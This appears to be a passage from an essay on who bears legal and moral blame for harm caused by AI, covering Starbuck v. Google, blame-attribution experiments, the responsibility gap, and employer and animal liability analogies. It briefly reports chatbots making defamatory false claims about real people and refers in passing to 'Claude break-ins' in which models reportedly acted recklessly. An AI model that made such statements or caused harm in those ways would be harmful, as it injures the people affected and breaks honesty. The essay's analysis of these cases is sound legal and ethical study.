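On July 24, 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had asked the Delaware court to end the case before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations, draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and let the case proceed if success is possible, even if it is not probable. Adams found it at least possible that the AI keeps track of its users and had counted them correctly. It was also possible that the AI can "review and understand its own programming" and had reported a real bias, a theory Adams called "sensational" but declined to rule out without evidence.

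Something possible in this sense may still be very unlikely. The experiments on introspection showed that chatbots' accounts of their own workings are often unreliable. The number of users is even more doubtful, because a model can't discover by introspection how many other people have received a particular answer. It would need Google's records. An exact figure such as 2,843,917 isn't good evidence that the model consulted a database, because a language model can write seven digits as easily as one.

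The chatbot's admission of bias might prove very little. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 1% chance Google engineered a bias against Starbuck, and that persistent questioning would produce an admission 90% of the time if the bias existed and 80% of the time if it didn't. The admission would then raise the chance that the bias exists from 1% to only about 1.1%. Starbuck's lawyers or Google's could test how informative the real admission is by putting the same questions to the chatbot about executives or politicians against whom nobody suspects a bias. If the questions produce admissions in those cases too, the one about Starbuck is very weak evidence.

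Starbuck has better evidence. He complained publicly to Google in 2023 and 2024, exchanged emails with one of its employees, and sent its legal department two letters that arrived before any of the 22 statements. The letters would support the claim that Google knew if they identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible. Both points can be checked without settling whether an AI can understand its own design.

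Adams also left open what difference Google's disclaimers make. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention them and Google hadn't put them in evidence, so the court couldn't tell who had seen which warning. Google relied on *Walters*, but the Georgia court decided that case after the parties had gathered evidence. Adams didn't find Google liable or decide that the AI's admissions were true. Starbuck will eventually have to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that the people at Google responsible for the statements acted with actual malice.

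In this lawsuit, the person seeking to hold the company responsible benefits from crediting the AI with more abilities, and the company benefits from crediting it with fewer. Saying that a system has self-knowledge can therefore increase its maker's legal risk as well as reduce it.

### What experiments show about wording and blame

Many critics assume that human-like language about AI draws blame away from companies. The best-known experiment on this concerns art. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500, advertising it as "not the product of a human mind". The money went to the Paris collective that had selected and printed the image, and none went to the software's developers.

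Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave participants a similar story, in which the art either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for copyright infringement. Some participants read that the AI was a tool that a human artist used, and others read that the AI was itself an artist. Participants then rated how responsible each party was and divided $400,000 in earnings or fines among the humans.

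The reported statistics imply at least 320 participants. If the two groups were about equal in size, calling the AI an agent had roughly these effects, in standard deviations:

| Party | Responsibility | Share of the money or fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Up 0.3 | Not included |
| Artist who used the AI | Down 0.4 | Down 0.6 |
| Technologist who developed it | Up 0.35 | Up 0.5 |

These are small to medium effects. (The printed p-value for the AI system, 0.0004, seems to be an error, because the test statistic implies about 0.005, but the result is significant either way.) Calling the AI an agent reduced the responsibility assigned to the person who used the system and increased the responsibility assigned to the person who developed it. The direction was the same whether there was money or a fine to divide. If this carries over to chatbots, agent language would help an airline that uses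 a chatbot more than the company that built it.

The experiment didn't involve injuries, and in 2020 few people had used a language model. A newer experiment suggests that people can blame an AI more without blaming its developer less. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compares how about 160 people judged two versions of a scenario. Average blame for the AI system was 49 points in one version and 68 in the other, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations. Average blame for the developer was 78 and 82, not a statistically reliable difference. In both versions, people blamed the developer more than the AI.

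In a separate comparison, mentioning the developer slightly lowered people's ratings of the AI and the human user. So blame can move between parties, but they don't share a fixed amount of it. Rankings can hide this, because one party can only rise if another falls. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, has participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible.

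Juries in many American negligence cases do have to divide a fixed total, by assigning each party a percentage of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) examines what happens when mock jurors assign some of the fault to an AI system and then have to divide the fault again without it. If the company that deployed the AI should answer for it, the company should take over all of the AI's share, but some of that share can go to the user or the victim. One participant wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility" and split the fault 12%, 47% and 41%.

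This can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a juror assigns 40% of the fault to the AI, 30% to the company and 30% to the victim, whose losses are $100,000. If the company takes over the AI's share, it is 70% at fault and owes $70,000. If the juror removes the AI and keeps the other two shares in proportion, each side is 50% at fault. The victim then gets $50,000 in California and nothing in states that bar claims by people who are at least 50% at fault.

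Other research has measured whether people attribute minds to language models, which relates only indirectly to blame. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

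People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a second study with 604 people repeated the result nine months later. The machine and tool videos didn't change these ratings, but the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. A deflationary explanation may therefore make people more careful with a chatbot's answers without changing their view of whether it has a mind.

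*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that companies might evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Molloy and Lorenz think the headlines about Grok helped xAI evade blame in this way. Both claims are plausible, but none of the experiments above tested whether reading "Grok apologizes" makes people blame xAI less. Researchers could test this by showing people the same story with either "Grok apologizes" or "xAI declines to explain" as the headline and asking how much they blame the company.

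### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the excuse points to a real problem. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough. A machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. It would be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine, so on this view nobody is responsible.

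The argument is strongest when it concerns one particular output. No engineer at OpenAI could have predicted that ChatGPT would accuse Arve Hjalmar Holmen of murder. But people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict how it will turn out. A driver who closes their eyes on a busy street can't predict which pedestrian they will hit, but they are still responsible for hitting that person. A company that releases a system whose outputs it can't predict also chooses to take a risk, though often a far more reasonable one.

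Harm can still happen when everyone has taken reasonable care. As with many accidents, there may be no one to blame morally. Someone still has to bear the cost, and the law can make the company pay without finding anyone at fault, as product liability law already does.

In 2024 the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed treating AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". They accept that current systems don't have intentions as people do, but see this as a problem for the law rather than an excuse. Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. If a business replaces an employee with a program that knows and intends nothing, those rules might stop applying even though the harm is the same.

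They propose judging AI by objective standards, such as whether its behaviour created an unreasonable risk, and holding responsible the people and companies that design, deploy and use it. A business shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by using a program in place of a person.

Under a standard of this kind, the court in Starbuck's case would compare Google's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done after two warning letters. That would probably be easier to prove, because Starbuck wouldn't have to identify someone at Google who knew that a particular statement was false. But American courts can't simply adopt this standard for public figures, because the Supreme Court based the actual-malice rule on the constitutional protection of free speech.

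Ayres and Balkin's standards would still make sense if their premise were false and some AI agents did have goals in a demanding sense. A court could still ask whether an agent had behaved in an unreasonably risky way and who had put it to work.

### Employers, dogs and tigers

The excuse assumes that the more a system acts for itself, the less its maker or owner has to answer for. The law doesn't treat employers this way. A delivery driver has beliefs, intentions and a conscience, but if the driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the job, the employer is normally liable. The driver is liable too, so the driver's responsibility adds to the employer's instead of replacing it.

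*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* also touches on an economic reason to treat AI in the same way. Suppose a clerk costs a company $50,000 a year and makes mistakes that cost customers $5,000. An AI agent would cost the company $40,000 and customers $30,000. The clerk is cheaper overall, at $55,000 against $70,000. But if the company has to pay for the clerk's mistakes and not the AI's, it will compare $55,000 with $40,000 and choose the AI.

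The principle has some truth in it. An employer usually isn't liable for what an employee does for purely personal reasons. Companies are also liable for less when they hire independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the work. In these cases, though, the victim can sue the employee or contractor, who may have money or insurance. A chatbot has neither, so if its maker and its user escape liability, the victim bears the loss.

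Animals are a closer comparison in this respect. A dog acts on its own wants, often against its owner's wishes, but no court would order it to pay for a bite. Its owner is responsible, and in many places is liable even after taking care. In American and English law, a tiger's keeper is generally liable for the harm it does, however strong the cage was. A tiger is dangerous largely because it acts independently, so its independence increases the keeper's responsibility.

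AI companies also have more influence over their systems than employers have over their employees or owners over their animals. An employer hires someone whose character is already formed, but an AI company trains its model and can test it before release. Evidence that a model has an unintended disposition is therefore also evidence about how the company trained it. After the Claude break-ins, describing the models as reckless agents implied more responsibility for Anthropic than blaming the configuration error did.

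The most useful deflationary reply to "the system acted by itself" is therefore that a chatbot has no money, no legal standing and no authority to speak for anyone. This would be true even if the chatbot had beliefs and goals, but lawmakers could change it. Claims Journal reports that in July 2026, Delaware officials unveiled a plan for a new kind of company, run autonomously by AI systems, that would have corporate personhood. Such a firm would be a separate legal entity, and its victims could sue it. But if it held $10,000 and caused $1 million of harm, they would lose $990,000 unless the law also required insurance or let them recover money from the people behind the firm.
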